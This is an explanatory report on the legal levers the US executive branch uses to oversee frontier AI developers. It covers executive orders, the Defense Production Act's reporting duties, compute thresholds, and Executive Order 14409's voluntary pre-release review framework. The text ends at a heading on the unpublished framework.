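# Executive-Branch Tools for Overseeing Frontier AI in the United States

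## What a president can and cannot order a private AI company to do

Frontier models are general-purpose AI models that match or exceed the most capable of their time. A few private companies, called frontier developers, train them. In the United States, these include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. No comprehensive federal law governs what these companies build or release. Bills that would require testing before release were still proposals as of July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Oversight is therefore done by the executive branch, meaning the president and the federal departments and agencies. They mostly use powers that Congress granted for other purposes, such as controlling exports, supplying the military and stopping deceptive advertising.

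Presidents usually announce AI policy by executive order, a written instruction to federal agencies. An order can bind a private company only through a power that a statute or the Constitution already grants, and most of the legal argument about AI orders is over whether such a power exists.

### How an executive order reaches a company

The Constitution does not mention executive orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them, but presidents since George Washington have issued them and courts accept the practice. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021) explains that an order has the force of law only if it draws on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on a power that Congress has delegated by statute. Article II covers command of the armed forces, much of foreign affairs and the duty to see that the laws are faithfully executed. Few orders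 on domestic matters rest on the Constitution alone.

The process for issuing executive orders does little to restrain a president. Under an order that John F. Kennedy signed in 1962, the Office of Management and Budget reviews each draft, and Justice Department lawyers then check its legality. Presidents have skipped these steps on important orders without legal consequence. The main check comes from the courts after an order is issued. A company cannot challenge the president directly under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions, but it can sue the officials who carry out the order.

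In the Defense Production Act, Congress authorised the president to make companies put defence contracts first and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In April 2020, during the pandemic, President Trump issued an order finding that meat and poultry met the Act's criteria. He delegated the power to the Secretary of Agriculture, with instructions to keep processing plants running. Any duty on a meatpacker came from the Act, which the order applied.

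Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), is the main current order on frontier models. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026, citing the Constitution and laws in general as authority but no particular statute. The order gives instructions only to federal officials. It includes developers only as partners in a voluntary framework for showing models to the government before release, and they can decline to take part without breaking any law. Section 3(c) rules out reading that part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance.

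### An imagined order: no release without approval

Suppose a president went further and ordered that no company may release a frontier model until the Secretary of Commerce approves it. A court would start from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Company v. Sawyer*. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills to avert the effects of a strike. The companies sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority, but later courts have relied more on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion, which sorted presidential actions into three categories according to what Congress had done about the subject.

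In the first category, the president acts with the express or implied authorisation of Congress. His power is then greatest, because he has his own authority plus all that Congress can delegate, and anyone challenging him bears a heavy burden of persuasion. The imagined order would fall in this category if Congress had passed a law letting the Commerce Department approve models. It has not, so government lawyers would have to find the authority in an older statute. The Defense Production Act is a poor fit. Its powers concern contracts and the allocation of resources, and Congress barred their use to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless the president makes two findings. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to defence, and that defence needs cannot otherwise be met. He would have difficulty showing that a model is scarce when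 anyone can use it through a website.

Even a new statute could be challenged in court, because the Constitution limits Congress too. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) examine whether requiring approval before a model's release would violate the First Amendment's protection of speech. They conclude that the amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and that courts would probably allow an approval scheme with proper procedural safeguards. They acknowledge that no binding precedent settles how far software counts as speech, but they see administrative law as the larger obstacle, because only Congress can empower an agency to run such a scheme.

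Jackson's second category covers cases where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. He called it a "zone of twilight", in which the president must rely on his own constitutional powers and the result may depend more on events than on legal theory. The government would most want to place the imagined order in this category, arguing that Congress has said nothing about releasing AI models. Congress's silence helped a president in a 1915 case, when the Supreme Court upheld his withdrawal of public land from private use without a specific statute, partly because Congress had acquiesced in at least 252 similar orders. There is no comparable series of orders for AI models.

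The president would also need a constitutional power of his own, most likely his role as commander in chief. Jackson would have given a president wide latitude to use that power against foreign threats, but none to use it at home in a dispute between industry and labour. An order covering a model that can break into computer networks fits neither category neatly. Government lawyers could fairly argue that a foreign cyberattack is nothing like a steel strike. But the order would still govern what an American company may sell to American customers, and Jackson denied that the military importance of private property lets a president seize it without support in law. An approval rule takes less from the owner than a seizure does, so the president would have a better case than Truman had, though still not a good one.

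A president's power is weakest in the third category, where he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress and can rely only on his own powers minus whatever Congress holds over the matter. Truman's seizure fell in this category because Congress had provided other ways to take private property, which he did not use, and had considered and rejected seizure as a way to settle strikes when it debated the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947. The imagined order would also fall here if Congress passed an AI law that, for example, required companies to test their models and publish the results but left the release decision to them. The civilian-market limit in the Defense Production Act gives a challenger only a weak argument that the order already falls here, because the limit applies only to powers under that Act.

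The Supreme Court has since said that real cases fall along a spectrum rather than into three distinct categories. Even so, Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, an analysis of Executive Order 14409, predicts that courts would immediately stop a permit system that lacked any plausible statutory backing. But a president who wanted such a system would cite some statute, however old, and the outcome would depend on how judges read it.

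### How judges now read old statutes

Three recent lines of Supreme Court decisions make it harder to find a new power in old words.

Under the major-questions doctrine, the executive must show "clear congressional authorization" for actions of extraordinary economic or political significance. Judges are especially skeptical when an agency claims a sweeping new power under a decades-old statute. In 2023 the Supreme Court applied the doctrine to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt under a law that let officials "waive or modify" loan rules. In 2022 it had refused to read a law about safe working conditions as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people. Using the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require approval for a technology as valuable as frontier AI would risk the same result.

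Courts also defer less to agencies than they used to. From 1984, judges generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute that it administered, a practice known as *Chevron* deference. The Supreme Court ended this practice in June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges now decide for themselves what the statute means, though they may find the agency's reasoning persuasive, and Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion. If the Commerce Department claimed that its power to allocate "services" included approving chatbots, it would have to convince the court that this was the best reading of the statute, not just a reasonable one.

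The third development concerns the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The Act lets a president declare a national emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad, and then block, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest. In 2025 President Trump used it to impose tariffs on goods from almost every trading partner. On 20 February 2026, the Supreme Court held 6–3 in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them, and that no previous president had found such a power in the Act in nearly half a century.

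How much this ruling limits an AI order depends on which parts are binding. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026) explains that only the reasoning about the Act's text had a majority. Roberts also invoked the major-questions doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergency statutes, but only Justices Gorsuch and Barrett joined him in that. Justice Kagan and two others thought an ordinary reading of the text was enough to decide the case, while the three dissenters found that the Act clearly authorised the tariffs. A lower court could therefore treat it as an open question whether the doctrine limits emergency powers, particularly where the government invokes national security. Roberts also tied his answer on foreign affairs closely to tariffs, a power that belongs to Congress alone in peacetime.

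The ruling also left the Act's other powers intact. Mark and Scher, writing five months earlier, thought that emergency powers might allow the government to restrict dangerous AI in a true emergency, and the decision does not rule that out. A president could plausibly use the Act to stop a developer from giving a foreign government access to a model. Using it to stop a release to American users would be much harder, because the government would need to identify a foreign interest in the property at stake. Its lawyers might point to foreign customers or investors. Such a use would be untested, since the Court expressly declined to define the outer limits of the power to "regulate" imports.

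### The levers that remain, and who holds them

A president who cannot impose approval by decree still has five levers. They differ mainly in whether a company can walk away.

| Lever | Legal basis | Main agency | Can the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compel information | Defense Production Act of 1950 | Commerce Department | No, while the Act is in force and covers the demand |
| Require a licence | Export Control Reform Act of 2018, for exports; no statute for releases inside the country | Bureau of Industry and Security | No, for exports under control: it must get the licence or stop |
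| Set contract terms | Federal Property and Administrative Services Act of 1949 and defence purchasing laws | OMB, General Services Administration and the buying department | Yes, if it gives up the sale |
| Persuade | None needed | White House, with agencies that test models | Yes |
| Punish false claims | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | Federal Trade Commission | No, but it can avoid making the claim |

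Most of the agencies belong to a few departments. The Commerce Department includes the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers export controls, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and guidance but does not regulate. Within NIST, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models and works with their developers. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Department of Defense (which the administration now calls the Department of War), decides which models have cyber capabilities strong enough to fall under Executive Order 14409. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks. The Treasury leads a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, and the Justice Department prosecutes people who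 use AI to break into computers. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) writes purchasing policy for the whole government, and the General Services Administration negotiates many government contracts. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer-protection and competition law.

A president can assign work to these agencies but cannot fund it beyond what Congress has appropriated. The Congressional Research Service points out that Executive Order 14409 relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its 2027 budget. The same limit applies to staff and computing for AI testing.

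Of the five levers, persuasion looks the weakest on paper, but the administration has relied on it most for reviewing models before release. Just Security argues that leading developers have an incentive to join a voluntary scheme because they can help write the rules, and because government approval of selected partners can help keep smaller rivals out. It made this argument soon after the order appeared, before anyone could observe how companies behaved under it. A simpler explanation, which fits the facts at least as well, is that a company may be legally free to refuse a request and still judge refusal too risky. The government asking for cooperation also grants export licences and awards contracts, and by July 2026 the administration had already required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities.

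### The orders from October 2023 to September 2026

- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, with reporting duties for developers of very large models.
- 20 January 2025: Trump rescinds it on his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which makes American dominance in AI the stated policy.
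- 23 July 2025: Trump tells agencies to buy only language models that meet principles of ideological neutrality, in Executive Order 14319.
- 24 November 2025: Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a science programme under the Department of Energy that Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* describes.
- 11 December 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws, under the title *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025).
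- 2 June 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on cybersecurity and voluntary review of frontier models.
- 5 June 2026: Trump issues National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, on the use of AI by military and intelligence agencies.
- 29 September 2026: Trump orders agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", as the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced.

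The September order illustrates the limits of presidential authority on a small scale. Trump could change the vocabulary of his own agencies, and he gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). He had to ask Congress to change the wording of statutes (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Six companies also signed an AI safety accord at the White House that day. The accord has no statute behind it, and Trump described it as "morally binding".

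Trump revoked Biden's order less than fifteen months after it was issued, and the next president can revoke Trump's orders in a day, without a hearing, vote or statement of reasons. Congress can make the contents of an order permanent by writing them into a statute, which Richards describes as codification, but it has not done so with the testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409. If an agency uses a statutory power to issue a binding regulation, the regulation normally stays in force after the order behind it is revoked, until the agency completes a new rulemaking to repeal it. Trump did not ask for any such regulation of developers in Executive Order 14409.

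## Compulsory reporting under the Defense Production Act

From 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required frontier developers to tell the government about their largest models. It is the only time a president has done this. Most of the order instructed federal agencies, but section 4.2 could impose requirements on private companies because it drew on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from businesses for purposes connected with national defence.

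### What developers had to report

Section 4.2, which the Federal Register (2023) printed in full, gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to impose the duties. They fell on companies that were developing, or showed an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". This was the order's term for general-purpose models whose abilities could seriously threaten security, public health or the economy. Each company had to keep the government informed about:

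- **Training:** any current or planned work to train such a model, and the physical and digital protections around that work.
- **Weights:** who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them.
- **Tests:** the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done to make the model safer.

NIST was to write guidance for the red-team tests. Until it did, companies had to report any results they had on four dangers: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to influence real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy or spread itself. This interim duty covered only tests that "the company has conducted", so a developer that had never checked whether its model could help someone make a pathogen had no result to report on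 that danger. Section 4.2 also gave Commerce no power to stop training or release if a result was alarming.

Separately, anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its location and computing power. This included companies that rented out computers but did not train models themselves.

The order required Commerce to define which models and clusters had to be reported, in consultation with the Secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence, and to update the definitions regularly. Until Commerce issued its definitions, a model had to be reported if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. A cluster had to be reported if its machines were in one data centre,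 were connected at more than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second.

At full theoretical speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold would reach the general-model threshold of 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. At 40 per cent of full speed, a more realistic assumption, it would need about 29 days. A company with half as much hardware would not have to report the cluster, but it would still have to report the same training run, which would take twice as long.

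BIS began with a pilot survey in early 2024. Outsiders cannot easily judge what the government learned, because the Act bars officials from publishing information that a company has asked them to keep confidential, unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defence.

### The quarterly rule that BIS never finished

On 11 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a regulation to add dates and forms to the order's general reporting duty. The proposal, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), would have amended the Commerce Department's existing rules for industrial-base surveys, the questionnaires it uses to find out what American industry can supply for defence.

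Under the proposed rule, "covered U.S. persons" would report to BIS every quarter and then answer any follow-up questions, according to the law firm Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*. *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters* (2024), from the law firm Akin, adds that each report would cover plans for the following six months. The proposal kept the 10²⁶ threshold for models and the 10²⁰ threshold for clusters, but raised the networking speed threshold from 100 to 300 gigabits per second, which would have exempted some slower clusters from reporting.

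The six-month horizon was probably the most useful part, because officials would have learned about a model from a report of planned training before the developer built it, whereas red-team results exist only once there is a model to test. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, records that companies with nothing to report would have had to affirm that each quarter. BIS could then have distinguished a company with no large training runs from one that had failed to file.

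BIS had not finalised the rule when Trump revoked Biden's order, about four months after the proposal appeared. A final rule would have outlasted the order. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so BIS could still have tried to issue the rule under the Act alone, but the new administration did not want to.

### Foreign customers of American cloud companies

Biden also used Section 4.2 to try to find out who was training large models on rented American computers. He based this part on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. In a message to Congress that the U.S. House of Representatives published, he tied the measure to an existing national emergency over malicious cyber activity, which President Obama had declared in 2015.

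The order told Commerce to propose two sets of requirements for companies that rent out computing power. First, these companies would have to report any foreign customer that used their machines to train a large model that could be used in cyberattacks. Each report would include at least the customer's identity and the existence of the training run. Second, the companies would have to make their foreign resellers verify each foreign customer's identity, much as banks do under "know your customer" rules. The reseller would collect the customer's name, address, contact details and means of payment, and the IP addresses used to access the account.

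The legal basis was stronger than it would be for an order about releases to Americans, because a foreign customer provides the foreign interest that the emergency statute requires. Under the interim test, a training run counted only if it exceeded 10²⁶ operations and took place on a cluster above the size threshold within a single data centre, so a customer might avoid a report by spreading the work over several sites.

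Commerce published a proposed rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when Trump revoked the order a year later. By then the department was also using export-control law, through the AI Diffusion Rule, to limit foreign access to advanced computing.

### Whether a survey power covers safety reports

The order cited the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the relevant power is in section 705 (50 U.S.C. 4555). It lets the president obtain information from any person "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require reports and records, inspect premises and take sworn testimony. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both. The fine is small for a frontier developer, but a court can also order compliance with a subpoena and punish defiance as contempt.

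The power covers only information that the president considers "necessary or appropriate" to enforcing or administering the Act. The president must also issue regulations that allow an inquiry only after a competent authority has defined its scope and purpose, and only if no federal agency already has adequate data. In 2003 Congress amended the Act to state that the power includes gathering information for "industry studies" of how well the country's industrial base can support national defence. Commerce relies on this language to conduct its surveys.

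A government lawyer defending the AI reports would start with how broad these words are. In the 2003 sentence, the power "includes" industry studies, which does not limit it to them. The Act's definition of national defence covers homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure as well as military production. In a statement on its proposed rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) argued that national defence requires models that can withstand cyberattacks and that foreign adversaries or non-state actors cannot easily misuse. The armed forces buy AI from the same few companies that sell it to the public, so they have good reason to ask whether a supplier's model weights are safe from theft. Developers replace their models within months, so a single survey would soon be out of date, which is an argument for repeating it every quarter.

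The opposing argument is that Biden's order served a different purpose from an ordinary survey under the Act. In one such survey, announced in Newsroom America in November 2026, the Pentagon and BIS will ask about 500 manufacturing organisations what is holding back 3D printing in defence production. The inquiry has a defined question, and the answers will help the government obtain things it needs. Much of what Biden's order demanded was information about whether a commercial product could hurt the public. A safety regulator would normally collect that information, and Congress has not created one for AI. A reporting duty with no end date also fits poorly with the word "studies" and with the requirement to settle the scope of an inquiry before it begins.

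Critics of the order made a broader version of this complaint. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, contrasted the order's reliance on a Cold War defence statute with its concern about "societal harms" such as algorithmic discrimination and job losses. Grabow (2026) argues in *The Defense Production Act*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, that presidents of both parties have stretched the idea of national defence so far that the Act has become a general tool of economic intervention.

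The Mercatus criticism applies better to the order as a whole than to section 4.2, where most of the questions concerned weapons, cyberattacks and theft. Grabow mainly criticizes subsidies, which raise different issues from a questionnaire. The decision in *Loper Bright* would weaken the government's case less here than elsewhere, because Congress wrote the president's discretion into the statute. The major-questions doctrine also looks like a weaker objection to a reporting duty than to a ban, since a quarterly form takes little effort to complete and doesn't prevent anyone from releasing a model. The government could probably have defended the reporting requirements on computing clusters, the security of model weights and tests for weapons-related abilities. It would have had the most trouble defending permanent safety reporting on models that no defence agency used or planned to use. No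 court ruled on any of these questions before Trump revoked the order.

Developers now voluntarily show some models to government testers. If a president tried again to compel reporting, a company could therefore argue that the survey power is unavailable because a federal agency already has adequate data. This argument would fail for any information the company had withheld, such as its training plans.

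### An Act that keeps expiring

The Defense Production Act expires unless Congress renews it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026), Congress has renewed it at least 53 times since 1950. Congress has let it lapse at least twice in the past forty years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and in October and November 2025. After the second lapse, Congress revived the Act until 30 January 2026, then extended it to 30 September in the annual defence bill.

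The latest extension, to 11 December 2026, is shorter still. The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) put that date into the text of a stopgap spending bill in August. GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reports that the bill became law on 2 September. In the first week of December, the main legal basis for compulsory AI reporting therefore had only days left unless Congress renewed it again.

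It is unclear whether the survey power would survive a lapse of the Act. The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* provision lists the few sections that survive, and section 4555 is not among them. But section 4555 itself authorizes the president to demand information while the Act is in effect "and for a period of two years thereafter". The government would rely on those words, and a company would reply that the section containing them had expired.

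*Data collection authority of President*, a provision in the laws governing the military, is a possible substitute for section 4555. It contains a nearly identical power to demand reports and testimony, without the wording that ties section 4555's duration to that of the Defense Production Act. But it can be used only to administer certain chapters on the defence industrial base, so it would be harder to extend to the safety of commercial models.

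Congress has not changed the survey power since 2003, apart from its expiry dates. The main proposal to change it is a House bill, H.R. 7688, summarised in the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would extend the Act to 30 September 2031 and raise the maximum fine for refusing a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000. Officials who leaked confidential answers would face the same higher maximum. The bill would also forbid the president to use the survey power to collect sensitive personal information. It would limit the separate power to prioritise defence contracts to declared emergencies, but the summary describes no such condition for the survey power.

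None of these provisions would revive reporting by AI developers. The closest would create a subcommittee on emerging technology to study how AI and other fields affect work essential to national defence, but it would impose no duty on companies. A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate. *Amendment to the Rules Committee Print 119–33* (Davidson, 2026), proposed in June, would attach the measure to the annual defence bill.

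While the Act is in force, a president could restore compulsory reporting without new legislation by reissuing section 4.2 almost word for word, though the thresholds would need to change.

### Why 10²⁶ operations is now a poor dividing line

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text behind it can estimate the computing power its training used:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

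Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations the computer performs per parameter for each token. It takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 400 billion (4 × 10¹¹) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10¹³) tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. This is a little over a third of the 10²⁶ threshold, so the developer has nothing to report. The same model would need about 42 trillion (4.2 × 10¹³) tokens to cross the threshold, nearly three times as many.

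Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and the estimate should count only the parameters used. If a model used a tenth of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the longer training run would take a tenth as much computing power.

| Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Above 10²⁶? | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10¹¹ | 1.5 × 10¹³ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes |
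| 4 × 10¹¹ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 1.01 × 10²⁶ | Yes | Yes |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ | 4.2 × 10¹³ | 1.01 × 10²⁵ | No | Yes, just |

The formula leaves out later stages of training, such as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Developers now use a good deal of computing power for these stages. The order did not specify which stages to include when counting the computing power used to train a model, so two companies could have reached different totals for similar work.

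Such a threshold is attractive because a developer knows roughly where a model will fall before training begins, while nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists. The threshold works as long as computing power is a fair guide to ability. On 4 December 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gave strong evidence that computing power no longer is. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. Under the interim thresholds of 2023, Anthropic would not have had to report those models.

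The figure seems to include the later stages, according to a clarification from Anthropic relayed by the pseudonymous forum user backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Another user pointed out that "most" leaves room for the company's largest models to have used more, and a threshold of 10²⁶ would still catch those. Other developers may also train less efficiently than Anthropic and exceed the threshold more often. They generally keep their totals secret, which is one reason the government might want to require reporting.

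Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish warned that a rule based only on 10²⁶ operations can miss capable models, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said such a rule had already left an incident connected with Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, outside regulation. Anthropic had called the figure a starting point when it supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower figure to cover more Claude models and to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors. This makes the proposal more credible, since companies seldom ask for rules that burden them more than their competitors.

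A threshold of 10²⁵ operations would cover all three models in the table, but it too would become less effective as training methods improved. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, lowering the threshold tenfold would offset only about two years of progress. Regular updates would help, and Biden's order required them, but BIS's 2024 proposal left the threshold for general models unchanged.

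Kaplan considers a threshold based on pretraining loss instead of computing power. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. A more efficient training method lowers the loss without using more computing power, so a loss threshold could cover a model that a compute threshold misses. It would still not account for gains from reinforcement learning. The Trump administration has chosen to assess abilities directly, using the NSA's classified threshold for cyber capabilities under Executive Order 14409.

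## Voluntary review before release under Executive Order 14409

The NSA's threshold grew out of alarm over one model. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would limit the release of Mythos Preview because the model could find and exploit security flaws in software. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports that the announcement set off "alarm bells" in Silicon Valley and Washington. A bank's engineers can use such a model to find and close holes in their own systems, but a criminal who gets it first can use the same holes to break in. Executive Order 14409 is meant to give defenders a head start by asking developers to show the most capable hacking models to the government, and then to selected organisations, before releasing them more widely.

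### The draft that Trump withdrew

Trump planned to sign an earlier version of the order on 21 May. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that he withdrew it at the last moment, when technology executives were already at the White House for the ceremony. He worried that it could weaken America's lead in AI. The revised version he signed on 2 June gave the government 30 days with each model instead of 90, Tom's Hardware reported.

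The 90-day review would probably have been voluntary, although The Next Web calls it mandatory. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026), published before the signing, described voluntary testing, and the lobbying firm BGR (2026) also calls the 90-day review voluntary. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President Vance, thought the cut to 30 days was a minor win for the industry and the rest of the order was much the same as earlier drafts.

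Intelligence agencies and the Commerce Department had also disagreed that month over who should test models. The signed order mostly favours the intelligence side. It gives the work on frontier models to the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which must consult Commerce through NIST.

### One model's path through section 3

Under section 3(b), a developer can ask the government during a model's development whether it will count as a "covered frontier model". A developer might ask, for example, if the model has become unusually good at attacking software. The answer could move a launch date by weeks. Companies want to know early, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

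Officials then assess the model on a benchmark, a set of tasks that produces a score. The order requires a classified benchmark that measures "advanced cyber capabilities". As the Congressional Research Service notes, the order does not define a covered frontier model, so the classified benchmark and its cut-off score serve as the definition. Agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score, only whether it reached the cut-off, or nothing.

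The order leaves a gap, because the 30 days of access apply to models that are already covered, but officials cannot tell whether a model is covered until someone has run it on the benchmark. Either officials must get some access before the 30 days begin, or the developer must run the government's tasks itself. The order sets no time limit for this testing.

The director of the NSA makes the determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cyber policy from the White House, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and other Defense Department officials. NIST is not on this list. Read strictly, the order's wording here lets the NSA director set the threshold but doesn't say who applies it to a particular model. However, Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) and the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based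 Frontier AI Safety* (2026) both treat the director as responsible for deciding which models qualify, and the government has not offered another reading.

A developer cannot refuse the label. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, objected that the NSA decides which models get it "through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest" (Breaking Defense, 2026). He describes the order's text correctly, but the NSA cannot easily test an unreleased model without the developer's help. Once the model is on sale, the NSA can test it as any customer could, but that is too late for a review before release. The label also creates no legal duty under the order.

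If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access to it for up to 30 days. The framework is meant to set the terms of access, including confidentiality, protection against theft by insiders, and limits on what officials may do with the model. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the time to examine offensive and defensive uses. The order does not specify what happens if they find a serious problem. Officials can ask the developer to add safeguards or delay the release, but section 3 gives them no power to require either.

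The developer and the government also choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to promote "secure innovation" and protect critical infrastructure, but the order sets no criteria for who qualifies. Section 2 separately directs agencies to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate, so such organisations are plausible candidates. In practice, the names seem to come from the developers. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes court papers in which the government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the National Cyber Director's office.

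### When the 30 days run

The 30 days run before the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which is different from public release. The word "other" implies that the government is the first trusted partner.

Roll Call (2026) correctly counted the review period back from the release to trusted partners. Many news reports mistakenly counted it from public release, including O'Brien's for the Associated Press and Forlini's (2026) *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, which both put the review at up to a month before that date.

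If a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 October, the government can have it from 1 September. The order does not set how long partners have the model before the public does, so public release could follow on 2 October or the next spring. The public could therefore get a covered model much more than 30 days after the government does, even if officials work quickly. If a developer released a model straight to the public, there would be no partner release from which to count back the 30 days. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer that offered two days would still be within the order's terms.

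The order also does not require the government's access to be exclusive. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), from the nonprofit's lawsuit to see the framework, describes a period of "exclusive access" before a developer could give the model to anyone else. Nothing in the order stops a developer from letting an outside testing company use the model in the same weeks, although the unpublished framework might.

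### What section 3(c) rules out

Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorising "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing new AI models, including frontier models. Licensing, preclearance and permitting all require a company to get the government's approval before it acts, so an official could not cite section 3 as the legal basis for telling a developer to wait.

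The clause prevents anyone from using section 3 as authority for a mandatory approval process, but it does not limit authority from other sources. It is therefore narrower than Defense One's description of it as a prohibition on such a process. Section 5 expressly preserves the powers that agencies already have by law. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, in a directive that led Anthropic to suspend two released models.

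Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court. A company that thought an official had imposed a licensing system could not sue for breach of section 3(c). It would have to argue that the official had no statutory power to act, which it could have done without section 3(c).

### Gold Eagle, the vulnerability clearinghouse

Section 2(d) deals with the software flaws that AI models find. If many organisations scan the same program with similar models, its maintainers can receive the same report many times, mixed with false alarms. The order therefore told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse that coordinates scanning, checks which flaws are real and prioritises repairs. The White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. It sits in the Treasury, with support from the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security, and open-source software providers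 take part, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Participation is voluntary, and GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* notes that success depends on whether companies trust the system enough to share what they find. Companies also need protection from lawsuits over the information they share. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 provides these protections, but they lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and were due to expire again on 30 September 2026. According to Protect Democracy's complaint, the Senate passed a stopgap spending bill in August that would extend them to 11 December, but the House passed a version without the extension. The complaint also quotes a senior official admitting that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged".

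### The unpublished framework

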